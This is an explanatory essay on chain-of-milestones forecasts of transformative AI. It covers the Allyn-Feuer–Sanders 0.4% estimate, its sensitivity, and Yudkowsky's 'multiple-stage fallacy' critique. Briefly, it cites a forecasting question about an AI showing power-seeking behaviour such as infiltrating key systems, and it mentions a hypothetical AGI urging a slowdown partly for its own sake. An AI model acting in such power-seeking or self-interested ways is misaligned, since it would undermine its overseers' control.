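# Forecasting transformative AI by splitting the path into milestones

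## How a forecast is split into milestones

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when AI will become capable enough to change the world as a whole, or of how likely it is to do so by a given year. Such an event has no precedent, so forecasters cannot base their estimates on how often it has happened before. Some forecasters instead break the path into milestones. A milestone is a named condition on the way to the outcome, such as cheap and capable robots, worded clearly enough that people can later judge whether it was met by a certain date. The forecaster gives each milestone a probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a chain estimate. Forecasters disagree about how far to trust these estimates.

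### What the forecasts are about

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky calls AI "transformative" if it is powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He mainly has in mind systems that could automate all the human activities that speed up science and technology. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Most forecasts in this field also give a probability and a date.

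Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can handle the whole range of mental work that people handle, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Putting a probability on AGI requires a stricter definition. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) needed one in 2023, when it offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). One of the two contest questions was how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043. On the contest page, Open Philanthropy (2023) defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". The judges, an anonymous panel of employees, disclosed that their own probabilities for AGI by that date ranged from about 10% to about 45%.

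The clause about cost is hard to meet. In their contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took it to mean that the systems must already exist and be working on a large scale by 2043. They call AI that meets this standard "transformative AGI". On their reading, a conversational AI as intelligent as a person would not qualify if it needed outsized computing resources to run. Under Karnofsky's definition, the same system might qualify if it sped up science enough. So two people can give very different probabilities for "transformative AI" while expecting much the same future.

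### Training, inference and the units of computing

Training gives a model its abilities. A computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, until the results improve. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce an answer from an input such as a question or a camera image. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs money every time the model is used, so whether AI can replace paid labour depends heavily on inference cost. Forecasters often state this cost per human-equivalent hour, the amount of AI work that replaces one hour of a person's work.

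The basic unit of computing here is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetical step such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* abbreviates it to FLOP and describes it as a common measure of the computing used in training. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed rather than an amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. A machine running at 10¹⁸ FLOPS would perform that many in a million seconds, about eleven and a half days.

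An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If one machine finishes a job in 12 days, a machine one order of magnitude slower would need almost four months, and a machine two orders slower would need more than three years. Forecasts of AI costs are often uncertain by several orders of magnitude, which is a factor of a thousand or more.

### Why forecasters split hard questions

Smaller questions can draw out knowledge that people don't realize they have. Most people would say they have no idea how many copies a year a new magazine on raising exotic animals would sell, as MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) observe in *Judgmental Decomposition*. Yet the same people would readily rule out 100 million copies, or fewer than 1,000.

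MacGregor and Armstrong tested the idea on 280 people and ten quantities. Some people guessed each quantity outright, and others built it up from parts. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, outright guesses missed by a factor of about 93 on average, while estimates from parts missed by a factor of less than 2. But for the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, which was 2,800, splitting raised the typical error from a factor of about 5 to a factor of about 47. Splitting helped mainly when the answer was a very large number that people had little feel for. The parts must also be easier to judge than the whole, and their errors must not all be in the same direction, because multiplying two components that are each 20% too high gives a product that is 44% too high.

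Those were quantities, but a chain estimate multiplies the probabilities of events, and there is less evidence on those. Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), three ways of recombining split judgments about yes-or-no questions scored better than direct judgments. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI forecaster answer 500 questions twice, once directly and once after researching three to five subquestions for each. The subquestions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. But the forecaster also had more research the second time, and it used the subquestions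 as background, without multiplying probabilities. A post entitled *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* raises the same kind of doubt about the older studies, many of which split up sales figures or time series, which is quite different from multiplying probabilities for a single event.

Splitting a forecast into milestones is meant to make it easier to examine as well as more accurate. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a summary of advice drawn from large forecasting tournaments, recommends breaking a problem into its knowable and unknowable parts so that the forecaster's assumptions are visible. Readers who disagree with the forecast can then identify the step they think is wrong, substitute their own number and see how much the total changes, which they couldn't do if they were given only a single figure such as 20%.

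Engineers have worked this way for decades. Nuclear engineers use fault tree analysis to trace a plant failure back to its possible causes. Event tree analysis runs forward from an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, through everything that might follow. A chain of AI milestones resembles one path through an event tree. But a reactor has blueprints, while *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that experts dispute the structure of scenarios for catastrophic AI risks as well as the numbers.

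### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on conditional probability, which is the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. For three events A, B and C, the chain rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule extends to any number of events, and each new factor takes all the earlier events as given.

Take a commuter who needs a bus, then a train, then a ferry to get to work on time. The bus is punctual on 90% of mornings. When it is, she catches the train 80% of the time, and when she has caught the train she makes the ferry 75% of the time. Over 100 mornings:

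| Step | Chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded | Mornings still on track |
|---|---|---|
| The bus is punctual | 90% | 90 |
| She catches the train | 80% | 72 |
| She makes the ferry | 75% | 54 |

She gets to work on time on 54 mornings out of 100, because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. Each step is likely to go well, but she is still late almost half the time. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the same calculation as a tree, where each event is a fork and the probability of reaching the end of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

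Karnofsky's essay contains a short chain of this kind. It starts from the two-in-three chance of transformative AI this century. If that happens, Karnofsky sees at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events. If both happen, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces humans can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three gives a rough minimum of one in six, or about 17%, for the whole chain.

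A forecaster can take the events in any order. Tsun points out in *Independence*, a chapter of a university course on probability, that "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so the forecaster can start wherever the conditional probabilities are easiest to judge. Reordering the events changes the individual probabilities, but their product stays the same if they are correct.

### When the multiplication is valid

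The chain rule is a theorem, but a forecaster can apply it to the wrong list of events or use the wrong probabilities. Two conditions guard against these errors.

The first is that every step must be necessary. If the commuter can take a taxi to the pier when she misses the train, the train is no longer a requirement and 54% is too low. A network in Tsun's chapter shows how large the error can be. A message can travel from A to D through B or through C, and each route has two links. Suppose that each link works 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each route then works 64% of the time. The message needs only one working route, so its chance of arriving is 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.64 × 0.64, or about 87%. (The subtraction corrects for counting the cases in which both routes work twice.) A forecaster who considered only the route through B would estimate 64% instead of 87%.

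The other condition is that each probability must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Over all mornings, including those when the bus is late, the commuter catches the train 72% of the time and the ferry 54% of the time. These unconditional probabilities are correct, but multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.72 × 0.54, or 35%, instead of the true figure of 54%, because the calculation counts the late bus three times.

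That mistake is easy to see because the commuter cannot catch the train without the bus, but it is harder to spot when no event causes another. In another of Tsun's examples, someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it three times. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 90%. Before any result is known, the chance of heads on each flip is 60%, and multiplying 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives about 22%. The real chance of three heads is about 38%. A first head is evidence that the coin is the 90% one, which raises the chance of a second head to 75%, and two heads raise the chance of a third to 84%. Reaching a milestone can likewise be evidence about what sort of world the forecaster is in.

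Success at one step can also make later steps less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to regulate much more heavily if AGI has arrived and its costs are falling fast, so they assign a lower probability to escaping disruptive regulation with AGI than without it. The conditional and unconditional probabilities are equal only when the events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happened gives the forecaster no information about the others.

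The product equals the probability of the outcome only if the steps, taken together, are also enough to bring it about. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders state this requirement for their own list. If a chain leaves out something the outcome needs, its product is too high.

### From a milestone to an event with a date

A milestone such as "robots become cheap" has to be made more precise before anyone can forecast it, because two people could look at the same robots in 2043 and disagree about whether it had happened. Forecasters call this step operationalization. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes it as turning a question about the future into one that leaves no room for later dispute. Its example of a question that is too vague is whether there will be "major progress" in some field of research by 2030, since people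 could disagree about what counts as "major". One of the study's finished questions is whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour such as infiltrating key systems. This version specifies a date, a cost threshold and the kind of behaviour that counts.

Even a carefully worded question can be unanswerable. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions with precise criteria, and when an expert checked 100 of them, three had no valid answer. Two of the three relied on sources that did not publish the necessary data.

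For the cost of AI labour, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a threshold of $25 an hour, which covers inference, a robot body where the task needs one, and a share of the cost of training. They estimate that this is more than 90% of the world's workers earn, and they deliberately set it high so that the forecast would not depend on minor disagreements about wages. Raising the threshold to $250 would make the milestone easier to reach and therefore more probable, while lowering it to $2.50 would have the opposite effect. The date matters just as much, since they put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1% but consider it rather likely by 2100.

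### Where forecasters part ways

Some forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps because they think people intuitively underestimate how many things have to go right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do this with ten steps and get a 0.4% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Others distrust multiplying many probabilities because it can make a likely event look unlikely, a problem that AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy". Still others model quantities such as computing power and cost from year to year, and estimate when these will reach the levels that transformative AI requires.

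## The case for a long chain of milestones

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made the ten-step forecast. Allyn-Feuer, who has a doctorate in bioinformatics, was a director of AI product at the drug company GSK. Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, had studied semiconductor physics, advised chip companies and placed well in several forecasting tournaments. They wrote that they anticipated "stunning advancements in AI" over the next twenty years. Their forecast for 2043 is only 0.4%, even though they consider seven of their ten steps more likely than not.

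### Outcomes that would fall short

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply every part of the contest's definition. An AGI that is too expensive to use in place of people does not meet it, even if it clearly surpasses them. Neither does one that is cheap but outperforms people at some jobs and fails at others. In both cases, employers would still need human workers on a large scale.

When readers questioned the definition online, Sanders described more cases that it excludes. He argued that an AGI that runs a company by instructing human employees has not automated their work, so robots have to be on the list. He said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities to AI that was merely as smart as humans, or to AI that more than doubled the world's economic output. He also agreed with one reader that some kind of AGI was far more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI.

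This strictness limits how the 0.4% can be used. Open Philanthropy wrote on its contest page that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. A superhuman system might pose such a threat without any robots and at far more than $25 an hour. Removing the robot and cost steps from the chain raises the product from 0.4% to about 4.2%, though this figure is rough because some of the remaining probabilities assume that the removed steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered the question that the contest defined, so the gap is not an error on their part, but their estimate is not suited to someone who mainly wants to know how soon AI could become dangerous.

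### The ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders sort the steps into software, hardware and sociopolitical factors. Each probability in the table is conditional on the success of the steps above it, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities down to that row.

| Group | Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
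| Software | People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Hardware | Inference cost falls below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Hardware | People invent cheap, quality robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Hardware | Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Sociopolitical | Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
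| Sociopolitical | AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Sociopolitical | Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Sociopolitical | Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Sociopolitical | Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The algorithms in the first row are AI methods that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. The learning step is included because, if those methods arrive in the late 2030s, a system that must learn each job at human speed, by trying things in the real world and waiting for the results, may not finish by the 2043 deadline. The hourly cost is based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, with allowance for AI needing far less or far more. The robots have to do physical work at a competitive price, and there have to be enough chips and power stations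 to run AI across the whole economy.

A derailment is an event that pushes transformative AGI past 2043. The 70% for wars is the estimated chance that no war does this. The other 30% is not the chance of war, because most wars, according to the paper, would not cause such a delay. "AI-caused delay" includes the possibility that a superintelligent but expensive AGI warns people to slow down, for its own sake as well as theirs.

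The last five probabilities assume a world that is otherwise on track for transformative AGI, as Sanders clarified in reply to a reader. They can't assume that the first five steps have all happened, because transformative AGI would then already exist and a war could no longer prevent it. The first five rows together give a probability of about 1.1% that transformative AGI arrives if nothing derails it, and the last five give a probability of about 38% that a world otherwise on track avoids derailment. Sanders added that AGI would probably come well before transformative AGI, so governments could be reacting to AGI while transformative AGI was still years away.

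By the paper's estimates, most futures fail at one of the first three milestones. In 40% of them, nobody finds the algorithms in time. In another 36%, the algorithms exist but AGIs cannot learn fast enough, and in 20%, AGIs learn fast enough but cost too much to run. Less than 4% of futures reach the robotics milestone. The five derailments seem minor only because they come last, when few futures remain, and they would cut a 50% forecast to 19%.

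### Why intuition might run too high

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe this number as much lower than they would otherwise have guessed, and they attribute the difference to futures that are easy to overlook. They argue that a chain of milestones helps a forecaster list the many ways in which humanity could make "partial but incomplete progress", such as the 20% of futures in which AGIs learn quickly but cost too much. People in one of those futures might see AI design drugs and prove theorems, and they would have good reason to think the world had changed, but that future would still count as a miss in the forecast.

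In the online discussion, Sanders pointed out the related mistake of treating a low probability of derailment as zero. Each of the five derailments in the table is unlikely on its own, and the most probable ones, regulation and war, have a 30% chance each. But the chance of avoiding all five is only 38%, so a forecaster who dismissed them one at a time would miss that at least one is more likely than not to happen. The effect grows with the length of the list. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, all ten succeed 35% of the time. At 80% each the figure is 11%, and at 70% it is about 3%.

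The paper also argues that people overestimate what can happen in twenty years. Problems much easier than AGI have taken longer, and AI scientists have a long record of expecting progress too soon. Sanders conceded that this record is mixed, since other people confidently ruled out achievements that then happened.

These are reasons to doubt a high intuitive forecast, but they do not show that the chain's forecast is better. The chain can correct intuition only if the listed steps are all necessary, because multiplying their probabilities lowers the forecast even for an outcome that could happen without some of them. Someone who intuitively says 20% may be ignoring half of the requirements, or may have correctly sensed that some of the listed steps are not required.

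### How far the number moves

Readers could disagree with any of the ten figures, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried more generous ones. In one test they removed all the software and sociopolitical steps, in effect assuming that the algorithms exist, AGIs learn quickly and nothing derails development. Multiplying the three remaining hardware probabilities gives 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46, or 4.4%. In another test they doubled every software and hardware probability, capped at 100%, and dropped the two deliberate slowdowns, regulation and AI-caused delay.

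In the second test, doubling makes the algorithms and the robots certain, and raises the learning step to 80%, the hourly cost to 32%, and chips and power to 92%. The five probabilities multiply to 23.6%, up from 1.1%. The risk of wars, pandemics and depressions reduces that by 40%, to 14.1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this barely above 10% and take it as a sign that it is hard to reach a high forecast with probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

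The table below sets their two tests beside some others that use the same ten figures.

| Change to the chain | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| The learning step is certain | 1.0% |
| The hourly cost step is certain | 2.5% |
| Both of those steps are certain | 6.2% |
| All software and sociopolitical steps are certain (the authors' test) | 4.4% |
| All hardware steps are certain | 9.0% |
| Software and hardware probabilities double, with all derailments kept | 8.9% |
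| The same, without deliberate slowdowns (the authors' test) | 14.1% |

The forecast is robust in the sense that no single step accounts for it. A reader who rejects the whole hardware argument, which includes the paper's most disputed estimate, still ends up at 9%. Reaching 50% would require the ten steps to average about 93% (a geometric average, because the probabilities are multiplied together). The paper's estimates average about 58%.

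In another sense it is fragile. Going from 0.4% to 14.1% is a 35-fold increase, and most of it came without more than doubling any single probability. Two forecasters who disagree this mildly about each step would disagree enormously about the total. The 14% falls within the range of the contest judges' probabilities, while 0.4% is far below it. "Barely above 10%" is a fair description for someone who began at 50%, but someone who began at 0.4% would learn that moderate optimism about software and hardware, together with no deliberate slowdown, is enough to raise the chance from negligible to about one in seven.

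### Whether the framework is a trick

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and they concede that the difficulty of getting above 10% is there "by construction". They consider two ways their own chain could be unfair: it might leave out other routes to transformative AGI, or its probabilities might be too close to unconditional ones.

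They reply that their steps are generic enough to cover other routes. The first step does not specify a kind of algorithm, so a breakthrough from an unexpected direction would still count. They acknowledge that they firmly commit to one claim about technology, which is that transformative AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors, powered by electricity and made in expensive factories. They defend this claim at length, and Sanders's doctoral research was on technologies that might replace today's transistors.

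The reply works well for the algorithms but less well for the learning step, which not every route requires. Sanders acknowledged that slow learning would not be an obstacle if AGI existed already, and that it becomes a bigger obstacle the later AGI arrives. An early AGI could learn at human speed and still be ready by 2043. The 40% therefore has to cover both futures in which the algorithms come early and futures in which they come late but AGIs learn quickly. Suppose that a third of the futures with the right algorithms get them early enough, and that AGIs learn quickly in 40% of the rest. The step's probability would then be 60%, and the whole chain's would be 0.6%. The correction is small by itself, but it shows that wording a step generically does not make it necessary.

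Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that many of their conditional probabilities differ from those they would have given without assuming the earlier steps. If the world is on track for transformative AGI, they expect people to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and to have invented chips that are very cheap and efficient by present standards. Without that assumption, they say, they would give both outcomes substantially lower probabilities. Sanders told one reader that the unconditional forecast for chip production would be far below the 46% in the table.

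Some of their adjustments lower the forecast. They expect such a world to have heavier regulation and a higher risk of war and engineered pandemics, though a lower risk of natural ones. So they clearly did think about the conditions, rather than multiplying ten separate guesses about the world as it stood in 2023. It is harder to say whether they adjusted by enough. A forecaster can raise a probability from 10% to 46% because of the earlier steps and still be too low, if a world that had passed those steps would differ from ours even more than the forecaster assumed.

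Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also reply that the framework can give a high probability. They get 41% when they apply it to the year 2100, so multiplying the milestones' probabilities does not by itself force the result down to a fraction of a percent.

But the chain for 2100 has only nine steps, because the paper marks the learning step as not applicable, presumably because an AGI with decades to spare could learn at human speed. The nine steps must average about 91% to give 41%. With the learning step included at 40%, the result would have been about 16%. A fairer comparison leaves the step out of both forecasts, and the probability then rises from 1.0% for 2043 to 41% for 2100. That increase is still large, so the paper's point holds. The 2100 forecast shows that high inputs give a high output, but it doesn't show whether the inputs for 2043 should have been higher, which is the point in dispute.

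### Whether 0.4% is an overconfident forecast

Sanders told a critic that the 0.4% forecast, though it sounds very confident, is small because he was quite uncertain about the individual steps, to which he gave probabilities from 16% to 95%. He thought the critic was more confident than he was, since a high forecast requires near-certainty about many things at once.

An appendix to the paper develops the point with a weighted 20-sided die. Believing that a coin has a 0.4% chance of landing heads would take very strong evidence of tampering. Each face of a fair 20-sided die has only a 5% chance, so a much milder weighting can bring that down to 0.4%. The appendix compares forecasts in a similar way. A 0.4% chance looks extreme if a forecaster divides the future into "transformative AGI by 2043" and "no transformative AGI by 2043", but less extreme if the forecaster lists twenty scenarios and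 only one contains transformative AGI.

How much evidence a forecaster needs to reach a low probability depends on the starting point. To arrive at 0.4%, a forecaster who begins at 50% needs evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of about 250, while one who begins at 5% needs a factor of about 13.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that someone could reverse the list. It is just as easy to write twenty scenarios of which nineteen contain transformative AGI, and a forecaster who started there, at 95%, would need a factor of about 4,700. The number of scenarios on a list depends on how finely its author divides each side, so it is no reason to start at 5% rather than 50% or 95%. The appendix establishes that a small number need not come from an overconfident person, but it gives no independent reason to think that this one is right.

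One reader suggested that a product of so many guesses should have very wide error bars. Sanders replied that error bars on a probability make little sense, because the probability already expresses the uncertainty about whether the event will happen. He is right that someone torn between several probabilities should end up with a single figure, their weighted average, but the averaging can change the figure a great deal. Suppose someone thinks the ten probabilities are 90% likely to be about right, and gives a 10% chance to the version with doubled software and hardware figures, which comes to 8.9%. The average is about 1.2%, so even someone who thinks the paper's estimates are probably about right could not accept its title, which puts the chance below 1%.

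### What Sanders has said since

Neither author appears to have published a revised figure for 2043. The recent comments on Sanders's forum profile, as of December 2025, contain none, and in one he says he will probably stop posting there for a while. In his replies to readers, however, he adds a date to the forecast and concedes several points.

The paper gives probabilities only for 2043 and 2100. When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3%, "without much thought". He said ten more years would help a lot because people could use them to build factories, make algorithms more efficient, collect training data and recover from setbacks. He pictures the cumulative probability as an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for the first twenty years and then rises steeply, before levelling off if transformative AGI has still not arrived. On this curve, 2043 comes just before the steep part, so a ten-year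 error in the timing would multiply the forecast by about seven, even if the shape were exactly right.

Sanders also made concessions on individual steps. He called the estimate of how much computing AGI will need the most uncertain part of the analysis, and said he and Allyn-Feuer were open to changing it. He calculated that lowering their starting estimate for the brain by one or two orders of magnitude would raise the probability of the hourly cost step by 10 to 20 percentage points. That brings the full chain to between 0.65% and 0.9%. He was also open to a higher probability for fast learning, about which Allyn-Feuer was somewhat more pessimistic. And he accepted that they might have overrated the danger of a war over Taiwan, because they had in mind today's chip industry, which depends heavily on the island, rather than the much larger one their chain assumes. Removing the war step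 and raising the cost step by the full 20 points brings the chain to 1.3%.

The chain has five steps for events that could delay transformative AGI and none for events that could hasten it, such as an international race to build it. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer did expect AI to speed up its own development to some extent, and they allowed for this in the other steps. But when a reader proposed giving accelerating events separate probabilities, Sanders agreed that they had not done so, that the result would be much higher if they had, and that doing it would be "very reasonable". In hindsight, he also thought they should have spent some pages on how quickly AGI's computing needs will fall as it improves.

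He also used self-driving cars to explain what would change his mind. If driverless taxis still have trouble with crowded parking lots in 2030, he would lower his forecast for AGI. If they are common across the United States but rare in the rest of the world, and few people own a self-driving car, he would keep it the same. He would raise it if the cars surpass human drivers on many measures, not only crash rates. He would raise it much more if they could quickly learn to drive in places with unfamiliar signs and rules, and he would expect this ability to show up as a rapid spread from country to country.

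## The case that long chains give answers that are too low

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. Seven years earlier, in a Facebook post from March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same observation to argue against chain estimates of any kind. His main example was an American election, but critics have since raised the same objection to the 0.4% forecast.

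### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the news site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed the stages Trump would have to get through: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

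By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the result, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky bases his criticism on this gap. He accepts that a low forecast might have been reasonable in August, since Trump's success surprised many people, but he rejects the claim that a candidate who had already survived four stages would still have a 50% chance at each of the last two. The market price implied something more like 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention.

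The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. The bettors in March knew how Trump had done in the first four stages, while a forecast made in August had to cover every way he might have passed them, including narrow wins that would have left him weak. Even a perfect forecaster could therefore have given a number other than 74% in August. Still, a gap this wide suggests that Silver had not thought much about what four successes would reveal.

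In May 2016, Silver admitted that the early forecasts "weren't based on a statistical model", as Business Insider reported in *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. He also thought that 2% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", according to a passage that opens *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter thread. Silver could have reached a figure in that range with the same six stages by raising the probability of each from 50% to 70%, which gives 12% overall.

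A mistaken belief, rather than the multiplication, may have been the main problem. During the race, Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blamed commitment to "The Party Decides", a political science theory that party insiders largely choose the nominee. Analysts who believed it found it hard to accept what the polls were showing. Someone who held that theory would also have guessed too low if they had estimated Trump's chances in a single step. Splitting the question into six parts did not correct the belief, and let it lower the answer six times.

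### How the errors arise

Yudkowsky mainly objects that forecasters fail to update on the success of earlier steps. Some multiply unconditional probabilities, as in the example where the commuter's late bus is counted three times. He thinks even people who know to use conditional probabilities make this mistake, because they have to change their minds in response to something they have only imagined. A forecaster who supposes that Trump gets through New Hampshire has to work out what they would then believe about Trump, the voters and their own theories, which is much harder than writing down the supposition. If they had expected him to fail, his success would also be evidence that the people who expected him to succeed understood the race better, and those people's views on the later stages would deserve more weight.

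He also argues that people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Readers of the literature on overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. A cautious 90% seems harmless when the right figure is 98%, but the difference grows with the length of the chain:

| Probability given to each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
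|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

If a forecaster gives each step a 90% probability when the right figure is 98%, a ten-step chain puts the event's probability at 35% instead of 82%. With twenty steps, the forecaster is 88% confident that the event will not happen, when the right figure is 33%. Too much caution about each step therefore produces too much confidence that the event will not happen. A forecaster can also lower the answer by adding steps, and Yudkowsky warns that motivated sceptics will be tempted to do so.

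This error explains only a little of the 0.4%. It could well affect the five derailments, where the paper's highest probability of avoiding any one of them is 95%. If each derailment were half as likely as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate, the chance of avoiding all five would rise from 38% to 64%, and the whole forecast from 0.4% to about 0.7%. But most of the reduction comes from the first three steps, and reluctance to give a probability as high as 98% doesn't explain the paper's 16% for the hourly cost. A critic who thinks that figure should be much higher has to show that AI labour will be cheaper than the paper estimates, or that a world with fast-learning AGIs would differ from ours in ways that make AI labour cheaper.

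The remaining error is treating a step as necessary when there are ways around it. Suppose a step has a 50% chance, and in 40% of the cases where it fails, the outcome can still happen by another route. The chain should then use 70% for that step instead of 50%. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, since a candidate can hardly win a nomination without delegates. It matters more for technology. An early AGI could do without fast learning, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has objected that a surplus on one measure can offset a shortfall on another.

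### Whether it is a fallacy

The chain rule is a theorem, so the multiplication itself is valid. When Yudkowsky's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, several commenters objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy". One complained that the name blurs the difference between splitting an event into stages and making mistakes while doing so, which lets a critic dismiss a forecast merely for having stages. Yudkowsky invites this reading by ending with advice never to reason in this way.

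Yudkowsky's second example shows the difficulty. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people in the future could revive someone frozen at death. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that step would probably have very cheap computers. He said he had also looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none worth adding. He denied being a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

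Kaufman conceded part of the argument. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced. He illustrates the mistake with someone who gives a 50% chance each to war, war with Russia, and war with China. Those numbers are consistent only if the two wars would always happen together. He also agreed that it is "really hard" to absorb imagined successes fully, and that forecasts made this way therefore deserve less trust.

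A commenter under Yudkowsky's post explained why a footnote about conditioning might not be enough. By Kaufman's numbers, a patient had only about a 3% chance of being frozen well and kept frozen. If that happened anyway, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also improve the chances at most of the later steps. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and revise around thirty probabilities to match.

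Kaufman pointed out that two alleged real-world failures cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts. He did not search for cases systematically, and he ended by asking readers for more. His one example of success was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps such as visiting a website, signing up and paying. He reported that these estimates "do pretty well" and are much better than guessing the final rate directly. That is good evidence that multiplication works when the inputs are good, but businesses can observe thousands of customers at each step, while forecasters of transformative AGI have no past cases to observe.

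Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first "superforecasters". The participant remembered the project's top forecasters using the method "all the time" and could not recall anyone considering it inaccurate. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns questions that mostly resolved within months or a few years, but it still counts against Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the method altogether.

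The same errors can push a forecast up when someone argues that an event could happen in many ways. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, out of reluctance to go lower, will get 65%. People usually say only that there are many paths to the outcome, without writing out the calculation, which makes the inflation harder to spot. The 0.4% forecast contains an argument of this kind, because any one of five derailments is enough to prevent transformative AGI by 2043. In that part of the chain, reluctance to use extreme numbers makes derailment look more likely and transformative AGI less likely.

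### How people judge events in parts

Psychologists have found biases that support both sides. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning and the first had a 50% chance. They also preferred the first bet to one that paid out if they drew at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning. People seem to start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little for the number of draws. So they overrate events that need many things to go right, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suspect.

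In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, though an event cannot be less likely than the same event with an extra condition. People usually write out the steps and multiply to avoid this error, which is called the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky complains that people cite the fallacy to justify making anything look improbable.

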